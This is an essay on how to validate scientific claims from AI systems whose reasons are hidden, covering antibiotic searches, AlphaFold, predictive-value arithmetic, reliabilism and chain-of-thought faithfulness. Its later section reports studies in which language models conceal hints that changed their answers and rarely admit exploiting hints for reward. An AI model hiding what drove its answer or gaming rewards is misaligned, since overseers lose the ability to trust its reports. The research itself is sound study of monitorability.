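# Validating scientific claims made by AI when its reasons cannot be inspected

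## What it means for an AI's reasons to be hidden

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to propose drugs, materials, hypotheses and mathematical proofs, and AI developers have begun to use them for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Very often nobody can find out why a system proposed a particular drug or method over the alternatives. This is a problem because scientists usually judge a new claim partly by the argument behind it. A chemist who proposes a molecule can say what it should bind to and why, and colleagues can look for the weak step. Without that argument, the claim may still be true, but scientists need other evidence for it.

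A search for new antibiotics is a simple example of an AI whose reasons are hidden. In a study that *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes as a landmark, Stokes and colleagues measured how well 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from growing. They used the results to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights adjusted during training. According to the review *Revolutionizing microbial treasure troves*, the researchers then ran the network over more than 107 million molecules, tested 23 of them in the laboratory and found 8 new antibacterial compounds. The network also picked out halicin from a separate library of drugs that might have new uses. Halicin looks very little like conventional antibiotics, and it later worked against infections in mice.

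Before the laboratory test, each of those eight molecules was a candidate, something a model proposes for testing before anyone has established anything about it. A claim is a statement someone puts forward as true, such as "This molecule stops *E. coli* from growing." The reasons for choosing a molecule over the other 107 million are its design rationale, and here the only reason available was a high score. Such a rationale is opaque, meaning that people cannot inspect the steps that matter, cannot follow them, or cannot rely on them as reported.

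### Four kinds of opacity

The antibiotic network is opaque because nobody can interpret its computation, not because of how researchers built it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the training procedure is transparent enough that students in a first machine-learning class often write their own version of it. Anyone who has the trained network's file can look up every weight and, given enough patience, recompute the molecule's score by hand, but they still wouldn't know what about the molecule led to that score.

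An AI's reasons can also be hidden when its argument is written out in full but is too long or too strange for readers to follow. For example, a system might support its choice of molecule with a derivation from quantum chemistry that runs to a hundred thousand pages. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) describes the same problem in computer simulations, whose calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group can reproduce them in practice. No single member of a large scientific collaboration understands the whole project either, but someone understands each part, which may not be true of the derivation or the simulation.

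An AI's reasons are also hidden when the reasons it states did not produce its answer. A language model asked about the molecule will readily describe a mechanism in good textbook prose, but that mechanism may have little to do with the computation that led to the choice. This case is easy to miss because the model seems to have explained its choice.

Finally, a developer may know the reasons, or have material that others could use to work them out, and keep this secret. *How the machine thinks*, an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, lists deliberate corporate or state secrecy as a form of opacity separate from technical illiteracy and from the opacity that comes with machine-learning algorithms and their scale. Technical illiteracy matters less for scientific claims, because a chemist who cannot read code can ask someone who can.

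We distinguish these problems mainly because they have different remedies. Disclosure fixes secrecy, even if the disclosure goes only to a regulator under confidentiality. But it doesn't make an unreadable computation readable, so a company could publish all its model's weights and the chemist still wouldn't understand the model's reasons. If an argument is too long for people to check, a computer can sometimes check it. If a language model gives an account of itself, someone has to test whether the account is true. One product can easily have several of these problems at once.

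### Humphreys's definition

Much of the philosophical writing on the subject goes back to Humphreys, who defined opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque to them if they could never know all of this, given the kind of being they are. The antibiotic network is epistemically opaque to everyone today. It may also be essentially opaque, depending on how much methods for interpreting networks can reveal, which nobody knows yet.

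The definition relies on the phrase "epistemically relevant", which Humphreys deliberately leaves open because what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. One mathematician may need to see a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Most people who use a thermometer could not explain everything that happens between the heat and the reading, so thermometers are opaque to them if those details are relevant. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disagreed about whether the user of an instrument needs such details.

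Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, calls Humphreys's definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to the habit of attributing opacity to the observer's limits, arguing that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources. Beisbart's definition is probably more useful to anyone checking a claim, because it treats opacity as a matter of degree and a partial explanation of a network can be worth having. Humphreys's definition is still right to make opacity relative, since how much of the process a person needs to know depends on what they plan to do with the result.

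### How an idea was found and what supports it

Philosophers of science have an old distinction for this. The context of discovery is how someone came by an idea, and the context of justification is what supports it. The terms are usually associated with Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in the 1930s, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the separation itself to the nineteenth century. Before that, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton had described methods that were supposed to do both jobs. Follow the procedure properly and the procedure itself vouches for the result. As more scientists came to judge hypotheses by testing their consequences, the origin of an idea stopped mattering to its merit. A hypothesis that came to someone in a dream could be as good as any other if it survived the tests. (Philosophers still argue about where exactly to draw the line,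 and finding and testing an idea need not happen one after the other.)

Duede (2022) applies the distinction to neural networks and concludes that philosophers' concern about opacity has been misplaced. If a network's output is only a lead, and scientists support the eventual finding by other means, the network's opacity does not undermine the finding. One of Duede's two cases comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected that the geometry of a knot was connected to an algebraic quantity called its signature, but their idea of the connection was too vague to work with. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and its accuracy of about 0.78 gave them good reason to think a connection existed. They then identified the three measurements that contributed most to that accuracy. They used these to guess a formula, found counterexamples, and proved a corrected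 version.

The proof makes no use of the network, so the theorem would stand even if the code turned out to be full of bugs. Duede argues that when the mathematicians asked which measurements mattered to the network, they were only ranking its inputs, which anyone could already read, rather than inspecting its workings. Duede adds that a slower search through combinations of inputs would have worked as well. Likewise, the antibiotic search found eight molecules that stopped bacteria from growing in the laboratory, and that result would be just as good if a chemist had picked the molecules at random.

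So opacity does little harm to a lead that someone goes on to test, though "little" is not quite "none". Testing costs money, and somebody has to decide which leads deserve it. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, treat that decision as a sum: the worth of pursuing a hypothesis *H* is

$$P(H) = EEV(p(H)) - EPC(p(H)),$$

where *p(H)* stands for the decision to pursue *H*, *EEV* for the expected epistemic value of doing so (what scientists can expect to learn) and *EPC* for the expected practical cost. Each term is an average over the three ways the work can end, with scientists accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it or staying undecided. With 23 molecules and a quick growth test the cost is small, and a high score from an unreadable network is reason enough to go ahead. A clinical trial is another matter. Curtis-Trudel and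 colleagues also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness": models are so quick and easy to use that scientists may come to think ideas more worth pursuing than they are. A readable rationale would presumably catch some of the bad leads before anyone paid for them.

The serious harm comes when people treat the output itself as the finding. If the antibiotic team had skipped the laboratory and published the top of the ranking as a list of new antibiotics, their only evidence for the list would have been the network's past accuracy. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record is not enough on its own. Networks that do equally well on test data can behave very differently on new cases, and the ones that will fail are hard to weed out because nobody can inspect how they work. Scientists also cannot trust a network on the same grounds as a thermometer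 or a human expert, because they do not stand in the same relation to its workings. Duede does think that trust in such models can be justified, but on philosophically new grounds.

That imaginary list of antibiotics partly resembles Bacon's picture, because readers are asked to accept a result based on the procedure that produced it. But Bacon wrote his procedure down so that others could follow it.

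### When predictions turn into data: AlphaFold

In practice, the line between a lead and a finding can be hard to see. The best-known case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its reputation rests on a test that did not require anyone to know its reasons. In 2020 its second version dominated a contest called CASP. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* explains that CASP compares predictions with laboratory structures that nobody has yet released. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions to anyone, while laboratories had worked out roughly 170,000 structures by 2020.

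*Discovery of Novel Inhibitors of Aspergillus fumigatus DHODH* is a fairly ordinary example of how scientists use a predicted structure. The researchers wanted compounds that would block an enzyme of *Aspergillus fumigatus*, a mould that infects people's lungs. AlphaFold2 generated five candidate structures of the enzyme, which differed very little. It also gave confidence scores, which are its own estimate of its accuracy, and the researchers chose the structure with slightly better scores near the entrance to the pocket where a drug would bind. They used that structure as the target in a computer search for compounds, then tested compounds in the laboratory.

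The laboratory test directly addresses the claim "This compound blocks the enzyme," so the compound fits Duede's account of a harmless lead. The claim "The enzyme has this shape" was an input to the search, and a compound that works is only weak evidence for it, since a search with a somewhat wrong shape can also find something useful. The preprint *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that this is the normal pattern. Most users accept predicted structures without testing them, and later experiments aren't meant to confirm them, since checking each one would defeat the purpose of having AlphaFold.

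*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predicted protein structures with X-ray data from crystals. Where AlphaFold reported very high confidence, the median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.6 ångströms (Å), a unit somewhat smaller than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. The median difference between two laboratory structures of the same protein in different crystal forms was 0.3 Å. About 10 percent of the very-high-confidence positions were off by more than 2 Å. The predicted side chains, which stick out from the backbone and often make the contact with a drug, clearly conflicted with the data in 7 percent of cases. The rate was no lower for side chains that published papers had specifically discussed.

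For many purposes that is excellent, and Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses". They also want laboratory work to confirm the details, especially where a protein interacts with something the prediction left out, such as a bound drug molecule. Similarly, Randolph writes that the claim that AlphaFold "largely solved" structure prediction is true of a particular benchmark, but that researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape or how molecules bind to them. A blind test supports the kind of prediction it tested, but someone designing a drug may need a different kind.

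*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* takes the opposite side and argues that the predictions can count as scientific knowledge. It sets out three statements that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

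The preprint gives up the last of these. It argues that AlphaFold embodies some principle of protein folding, and that science as a social enterprise can know that principle even if no scientist does. The argument assumes that AlphaFold is reliable, which is what a person checking a prediction wants to establish. The preprint also explains why a good average is not enough. Someone who knows that one lottery ticket in a million wins still does not know that their own ticket will lose. AlphaFold errs far more often than one time in a million, and a chemist looking at one very-high-confidence position cannot tell from the score alone whether it is among the tenth that are wrong.

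*The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) describes how UniProt, one of the main reference collections of protein sequences, incorporated AlphaFold's predictions, and how other programs use them to judge mutations or as templates for further predictions. It reports that 631 of 20,504 human entries no longer matched UniProt's current sequences. The mismatches arose because the sequences changed after AlphaFold ran, not because AlphaFold made a mistake. In one zinc-transporting protein, the updated sequence had gained about 50 amino acids, which greatly changed the predicted shape. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the database has since caught up, but Tsitsa and colleagues point out that resources built on the older models remain out of date and may carry no warning.

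Predictions even help produce the laboratory structures that researchers would use to check them. An X-ray experiment loses part of the information needed to reconstruct a molecule, and crystallographers can recover it by starting from a similar known shape. *AlphaFold two years on* reports many cases in which an AlphaFold prediction served as that starting shape, some of them after every laboratory-derived model had failed. This would be circular if the starting shape decided the answer, but the evidence on that point is fairly reassuring. Terwilliger and colleagues used AlphaFold predictions to help build their own maps, and the maps still revealed side chains that AlphaFold had got wrong, so the X-ray data could correct the prediction. A program that uses a predicted structure as its template has no such data to correct it.

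When an AI's reasons are hidden, how to check its claim depends on the kind of claim. Researchers can test claims about the physical world by scoring the model's predictions on held-out data (data kept from the model and its developers until the final test), by running laboratory experiments or clinical trials, and by having other people replicate the findings with new data. The results of these tests don't depend on the model's reasons. A computer can check a formal proof line by line. When none of these checks is possible, reviewers and auditors can still examine how the work was done, but this is usually weaker evidence.

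## How much evidence a claim needs when its reasons are hidden

Suppose a chemist proposes a molecule to slow lung fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs, and says it should work because it blocks an enzyme that causes the scarring. Colleagues can use that reason in four ways. Before any test, they can judge the claim more likely if other work has tied the enzyme to scarring, or less likely if the enzyme is barely active in human lungs. They know the claim would be refuted if the molecule blocked the enzyme in an animal and the scarring continued anyway. They can estimate which patients a good result should apply to, probably those whose scarring involves this enzyme and perhaps not others. If a trial fails, they can check whether the molecule didn't reach the lung, didn't block the enzyme, or blocked an enzyme that was the wrong target.

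If the molecule comes with only a high score from a network, colleagues have to get all of this some other way, and a successful trial supplies just part of it. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill designed the first randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, to test the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. The results were positive. *Protocol*, a published plan for a review of face mask research, reports that Bradford Hill still did not consider the drug proven effective, because evidence about how bacteria become resistant counted against it.

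Errors are also harder to trace without a rationale. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, retells the story of an image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Knowing about the snow lets a user predict which pictures will fool the classifier, whose occasional errors would otherwise have no apparent cause.

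### What a passed test is worth

The easiest of these to replace with numbers is the probability before testing. Imagine 1,000 claims of the same kind from the same source, of which 100 are true, so that the base rate is 10 percent. Researchers put them all through a test with a power of 0.8 (a true claim passes 80 percent of the time) and a false-positive rate of 0.05 (a false claim passes 5 percent of the time). Then 80 true claims pass, and so do 45 of the 900 false ones. Of the 125 that pass, 64 percent are true. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. If π is the base rate, 1 − β the power and α the false-positive rate, then

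$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\pi}{(1-\beta)\,\pi + \alpha\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this arithmetic to medical research. He uses the odds *R* of true to false claims instead of the base rate, so a base rate of 10 percent is *R* = 1/9, and the formula becomes

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{R - \beta R + \alpha}.$$

Odds make the rule easy to remember, because each passed test multiplies them by (1 − β)/α, which is 16 here.

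With a base rate of 1 percent, 8 true claims and about 50 false ones pass the same test, and the PPV drops to 14 percent. If these claims then go through a second, independent test of the same quality, about 6.4 true claims and 2.5 false ones remain, and the PPV rises to 72 percent. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out the general formula for several positive studies. Their calculation assumes that the studies are independent and that researchers report all of them. The second assumption matters a great deal. By the same formula, a claim with a 1 percent base rate has only about a 10 percent chance of being true if ten teams test it and at least two get a positive result.

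Ioannidis also adds a bias term, *u*, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but researchers report as positive. The table shows what happens when *u* is 0.1, assuming bias affects each test separately.

| Base rate | One pass | Two passes | One pass, *u* = 0.1 | Two passes, *u* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 39% | 78% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 5% | 24% |

In some searches the base rate is far below 1 percent. Ioannidis imagines a study of 100,000 gene variants, ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. If the study has a power of 0.6, a variant that just passes the usual threshold has about a 0.12 percent chance of being one of the ten.

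Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's model severely understates what studies can show. Ioannidis (2007) correctly replied that the equations work with any threshold. A practical remedy is therefore to lower the false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.005. A single pass then raises the probability that a claim is true from 1 percent to 62 percent, provided the study is large enough to keep its power at 0.8. The model is also limited because it sorts every claim into true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) points out. A molecule that slows scarring by 1 percent doesn't fit clearly into either group.

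### Track records in place of reasons

All of this requires a base rate, which can be guessed from a claim's rationale or from how often the same source has been right before. In the antibiotic search, 8 of 23 laboratory tests succeeded, a hit rate of 35 percent. At that base rate, another molecule from the top of the same ranking that passed the test in the example above would have about a 90 percent chance of being a real antibiotic.

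With a sample of only 23, the true hit rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 16 to 57 percent, but across that range the final figure only moves between 76 and 96 percent. So a rough track record can be quite useful, as long as it comes from the same kind of case. The 35 percent hit rate, for instance, comes from molecules at the top of the list, and those further down would presumably do worse.

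A source with a genuine record of success can still fail when it moves to a new domain. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) mentions this as one way computer simulations can become unreliable, and the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket is an example. According to Durán, its engineers reused a guidance module that had worked on Ariane 4 without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path. None of the module's earlier successes involved a rocket that flew like Ariane 5. The new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the software to store in the space set aside for it, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

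A new version of a model raises the same difficulty in a milder form. It may well be better than the old version, but the track record comes from the old version, so someone has to test enough of the new version's claims to find out whether the hit rate has changed. Even when the model is unchanged and the domain is familiar, unexpected cases will come up. Duede points out that extreme cases are fairly common and vary widely in many kinds of real-world data, so a test set can include plenty of them and still miss the one that matters.

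The record is also useless if people hear only about the successes. Eight working antibiotics out of 23 is impressive, but an announcement that mentions only the eight would read the same if they were eight out of 23,000, a hit rate of 0.03 percent. Duede similarly argues that nobody can work out deep learning's overall success rate, because nobody has access to all the failed attempts to train a reliable model.

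### Why new data count for more

A fit with data supports a hypothesis less if someone adjusted the hypothesis to get that fit. Philosophers call such adjustment accommodation, as opposed to prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses "predictivism" for the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it.

Suppose ten laboratory results are already public, each of them positive or negative. A program that makes 1,024 random guesses at all ten results will produce, on average, one guess that matches them all. If the program's owner shows people only that guess, it looks perfect, but its chance of getting the next ten results right is 1 in 1,024. In the PPV calculation, the false-positive rate for the old data is close to 1, because the search continues until a guess passes. Passing therefore leaves the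 odds that the claim is true almost unchanged. For a forecast of the next ten results, the false-positive rate is about 0.001.

When people can see where a hypothesis came from, they can sometimes rule this problem out. A formula that follows from an established theory and has no adjustable numbers leaves little room for fitting it to the data. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it does not guard against overfitting, which means matching the chance features of a particular data set along with its real pattern. This seems right, and it explains why prediction matters so much for opaque models, since a reader who can't see whether the method guarded against overfitting can still check its predictions.

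Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, report considerable disagreement among philosophers about the value of successful predictions. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known results, has an epistemic advantage. Dellsén also notes that early writers commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by whether the theory came before the results. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, which may have read the "new" results during training without anyone realising. CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, avoids this problem by using unreleased structures.

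### One standard for every source

How much evidence should people demand, then, from a source whose reasons they cannot see? One answer is exactly as much as from anyone else. The best argument for it comes from evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks randomised trials above expert opinion and above reasoning about how a treatment ought to work. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, describe the movement as a reaction to "eminence-based medicine", in which the judgement of respected experts settled the matter. Those experts had reasons, and some of the reasons were terrible. The philosopher Jeremy Howick lists bloodletting, putting babies to sleep on their stomachs and certain drugs for irregular heartbeats as practices that a plausible mechanism seemed to support and that turned out to be useless or harmful. If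 good reasons mislead doctors this often, an AI's molecule that does well in a large trial is not obviously worse off for lacking them. (Doctors also adopted aspirin without knowing how it worked.)

"The same standard" is ambiguous because it can mean either the same test or the same final confidence. Passing the same test leaves one claim at 64 percent confidence and another at 14. To reach the same confidence, the claim with the lower base rate needs more testing.

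A trial from 2001 shows that people demand more evidence for some claims than for others. *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (Williamson, 2019) describes how Leonard Leibovici took the records of patients who had bloodstream infections in Israel between 1990 and 1996, and arranged for someone to pray for one group of them in 2000. That group had had shorter fevers and shorter hospital stays. The trial was tongue-in-cheek, but its design was fine and its result was statistically significant. Almost no one concludes that prayer works backwards in time, because the prior probability is practically zero. An opaque AI's claim is rarely that implausible. Physics gives people strong grounds to reject retroactive prayer, whereas they usually have no grounds either to accept or to reject an AI's claim about a molecule, and the AI's track record can supply some.

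### Is a reliable process enough?

Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing a result because it came from a reliable process, even if they cannot follow the process. They call this view computational reliabilism and developed it for computer simulations, adapting a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from such a machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, but a good cup that a bad machine makes by luck does not.

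Goldman's original theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask researchers for reasons, and they name four sources:

- verification (checking that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it) and validation (comparing its results with measurements);
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that persist across differently built models;
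- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy provide an example of robustness. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented whole populations linked by travel. Their predictions agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak and differed by 5 to 10 percent on how many people it would affect. The researchers could trace that difference to the second model's less detailed representation of who meets whom.

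The best argument for reliabilism is that readable reasons can support a bad conclusion. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) considers an algorithm that labels people as criminals or non-criminals. Someone who inspects its workings can find a reason for each label and may feel justified in believing it. If they asked instead whether the algorithm is reliable, they would conclude that it should not be labeling people this way at all.

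Some of the four sources provide little support for AI, though. Programmers can verify the code of an epidemic simulation against its equations. A network that scores molecules has only examples to learn from, so confidence in it depends mostly on validation and its track record, which have the weaknesses described above. Durán and Formanek also require the checks to be reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

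Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the theory sets no threshold for reliability. They think the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. It also depends on who reads the output. When a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may treat it as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Most users can't judge those limits themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would have access to the developers' main design choices, which would restore some transparency.

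Humphreys raises a deeper objection, that a single error can be bad enough to destroy trust in a process even if it barely changes the average. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect and then places an innocent person at a crime scene. He replies that such errors occur when one of the supports for reliability is missing, inadequate or incorrect, and that people should set conditions for suspending or revising their trust accordingly. Formal verification of the Ariane module, for example, would have caught the fault. This reply is reasonable but easier to apply after an accident than before, because someone has to notice that a support is missing.

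### Asking for a mechanism

Some philosophers think that, at least in medicine, establishing a causal claim takes more than reliable statistics. The Russo–Williamson thesis, named after Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, is that it normally requires showing both that the cause and effect are correlated once other factors are accounted for, and that some mechanism links them and can explain the correlation. The best argument for the thesis is that evidence of a mechanism helps rule out the many other explanations for a correlation, including chance, bias and a hidden common cause.

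The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) considers evidence about mechanisms alongside human studies when it judges whether something causes cancer. Two large studies found a correlation between the heaviest mobile phone use and certain cancers, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak, and the agency judged chance or bias the most likely explanation. In 2002, the agency found the evidence in humans too limited to call aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, a cause of cancer. Some years later, human studies had added little, but there was much more evidence about the mechanism, and the agency concluded that the substance does cause cancer.

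Claims made by opaque AI can still satisfy the thesis. The mechanism it requires is in the patient's body, not in the model, so laboratory scientists can look for it after the model has made its proposal. They must establish that the mechanism exists, but they need not know its details. Williamson accepts that enough large, well-run trials with consistent results can sometimes establish this on their own, by ruling out every other explanation, although he thinks these conditions are very rarely met. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the thesis ambiguous and defends only weaker versions of it.

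Critics reply that mechanisms misled the doctors on Howick's list. The philosopher Alex Broadbent calls finding mechanisms a good goal for causal research but "a lousy method". In a recent example, on one account cited by Jones and colleagues, aducanumab won accelerated approval from the US Food and Drug Administration largely on mechanistic evidence and was later abandoned. Williamson answers Howick's cases by pointing out that the thesis also requires a correlation, so a plausible mechanism was never supposed to be sufficient. Jones and colleagues add that reviewers can assess mechanistic studies for bias just as they assess trials. Both answers are fair, but an AI's claim carries a further risk because a system that can produce a molecule can also produce a plausible mechanism for it. Evidence for the mechanism therefore has to come from experiments rather than from the system's explanation.

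### When there are more claims than anyone can check

Another reason to demand more evidence is the number of claims AI can test. Ioannidis argued that findings are less likely to be true when researchers test many relationships with little preselection, and when they have more freedom in how they analyse the data. AI makes both easier. (In 2005 he already gave "artificial intelligence methods" as an example of techniques still under experimentation, where researchers report only the best results.) A person or another model may also have selected the most convincing claims before they reach a reader. If a system learns to produce claims that pass this selection, looking convincing is no longer evidence that a claim is true.

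The reply is that large numbers do not by themselves make a claim false. The antibiotic network chose from an enormous library, and its hit rate was still about a third. What matters is the base rate among the claims that come out, which is something people can measure. A higher bar also throws away true claims. In the example with a base rate of 1 percent, only 6.4 of the ten true claims survive two tests. So it makes more sense to decide how confident people need to be for a given use, and let the base rate determine how much testing that takes, than to penalise a claim because a machine produced it. If nobody knows the base rate, assuming a low one is prudent. (Testing many candidates at once also calls for statistical corrections.)

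Someone still has to test the claims. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that as AI makes hypotheses, code and analysis easy to produce, the scarce parts of science become choosing questions, getting access to the physical world, working out what the evidence supports, and taking responsibility for decisions. In his hypothetical example, AI agents propose ten thousand compositions for a material that can survive an extreme environment, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme chooses six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two.

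DeBardeleben accepts that capable AI should also make checking less work, up to a point, since checking involves a lot of reasoning. But reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. He contrasts claims that need measurements with problems that can be solved and checked entirely by computer. For example, one public table lists the largest known networks of a certain mathematical kind in 126 categories, and a program can check any proposed entry exactly. By 7 October 2026, the table had gained 192 new records that year, spread over 80 of the categories, though he doesn't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

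Several models can also agree on the same mistake if they share training data, so their agreement cannot replace the missing measurement. Similarly, every project in a research programme can look plausible while all of them rest on one wrong assumption. DeBardeleben advises reserving some laboratory capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind everything else. That capacity has to come from the same two slots on the instrument schedule.

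## What a model's own explanation is worth

Scientists could save laboratory time if they could recover a model's missing reasons and use them to drop bad candidates before testing. They can look for those reasons in what a language model writes about its own thinking, or in the network itself. The explanation they find can be a claim about the model ("The model chose this molecule because it should block the enzyme") or about the lung ("This molecule slows scarring because it blocks the enzyme"). A model can accurately report why it chose a molecule and still be wrong about the enzyme, or it can make up a reason afterwards that happens to be right.

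### Testing written reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines the faithfulness of such text as the extent to which its steps correspond to the mechanisms that produced the answer. Those mechanisms are hard to inspect directly, so researchers often introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

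Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. Young counts the second answer as influenced by the hint only if the model switched to D from a different option. A second language model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the second model finds this acknowledgment.

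Early results from this kind of test were mixed. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the influence of a planted cue 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without that training. They called the increase promising. Later that year, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

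In Young's own tests, faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7 percent. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79 percent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36 percent of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

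These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' test and 75 percent in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young rescored the same answers with a second method, which starts with a keyword search, the average rose to 83 percent and Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68 to 99 percent.

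A hint may have changed a model's answer even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it. In Young's experiment, hints written as text changed the answer about 34 percent of the time. If a model acknowledges 70 percent of such influences and never mentions a hint it didn't use, a chain of thought that omits the hint lowers the probability that the hint changed the answer from 34 percent to about 14. If the model acknowledges only 25 percent, the probability falls only to about 28 percent, so the reader learns very little from the omission.

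People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. A scientist who wants to know why a model recommended a molecule should therefore ask for the full reasoning, not just the final answer.

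Influence on a research assistant is more likely to come from a document or a database than from an imaginary Stanford professor. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to this situation by studying answers that models tailored to somebody's preference. All 15 models were less likely to mention the tailoring when the preference was only implied than when it was stated outright. They were also less likely to mention it when the preference came through a software tool instead of the user's message.

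Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. In one example, a prompt for a historical timeline said that Woodrow Wilson was not neutral, but the model followed its knowledge of the real Wilson. In 27 of 30 attempts, its reasoning did not mention how it would portray him. In the other three, it stated as fact that he was neutral, without mentioning that the prompt had said the opposite.

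Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but also work in which reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. So a long calculation that a model could not have done without writing it down is fairly good evidence of how it reached its result, and much better evidence than a paragraph it writes afterwards, when a chemist asks why it recommended a molecule. Such calculations may be getting less common, since recent models can solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the first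 long stage of a model's training.

### Looking for reasons inside the network

Many networks that propose molecules write no reasoning, so researchers have to extract the reasons some other way. In *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*, Wong and Collins (2023) describe how their team did this in a search for drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*. The team measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium from growing and whether the compounds killed three types of human cell. Networks trained on these results then scored about 12 million compounds. The team kept those with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity and an unfamiliar structure. After further chemical filters, 3,646 remained.

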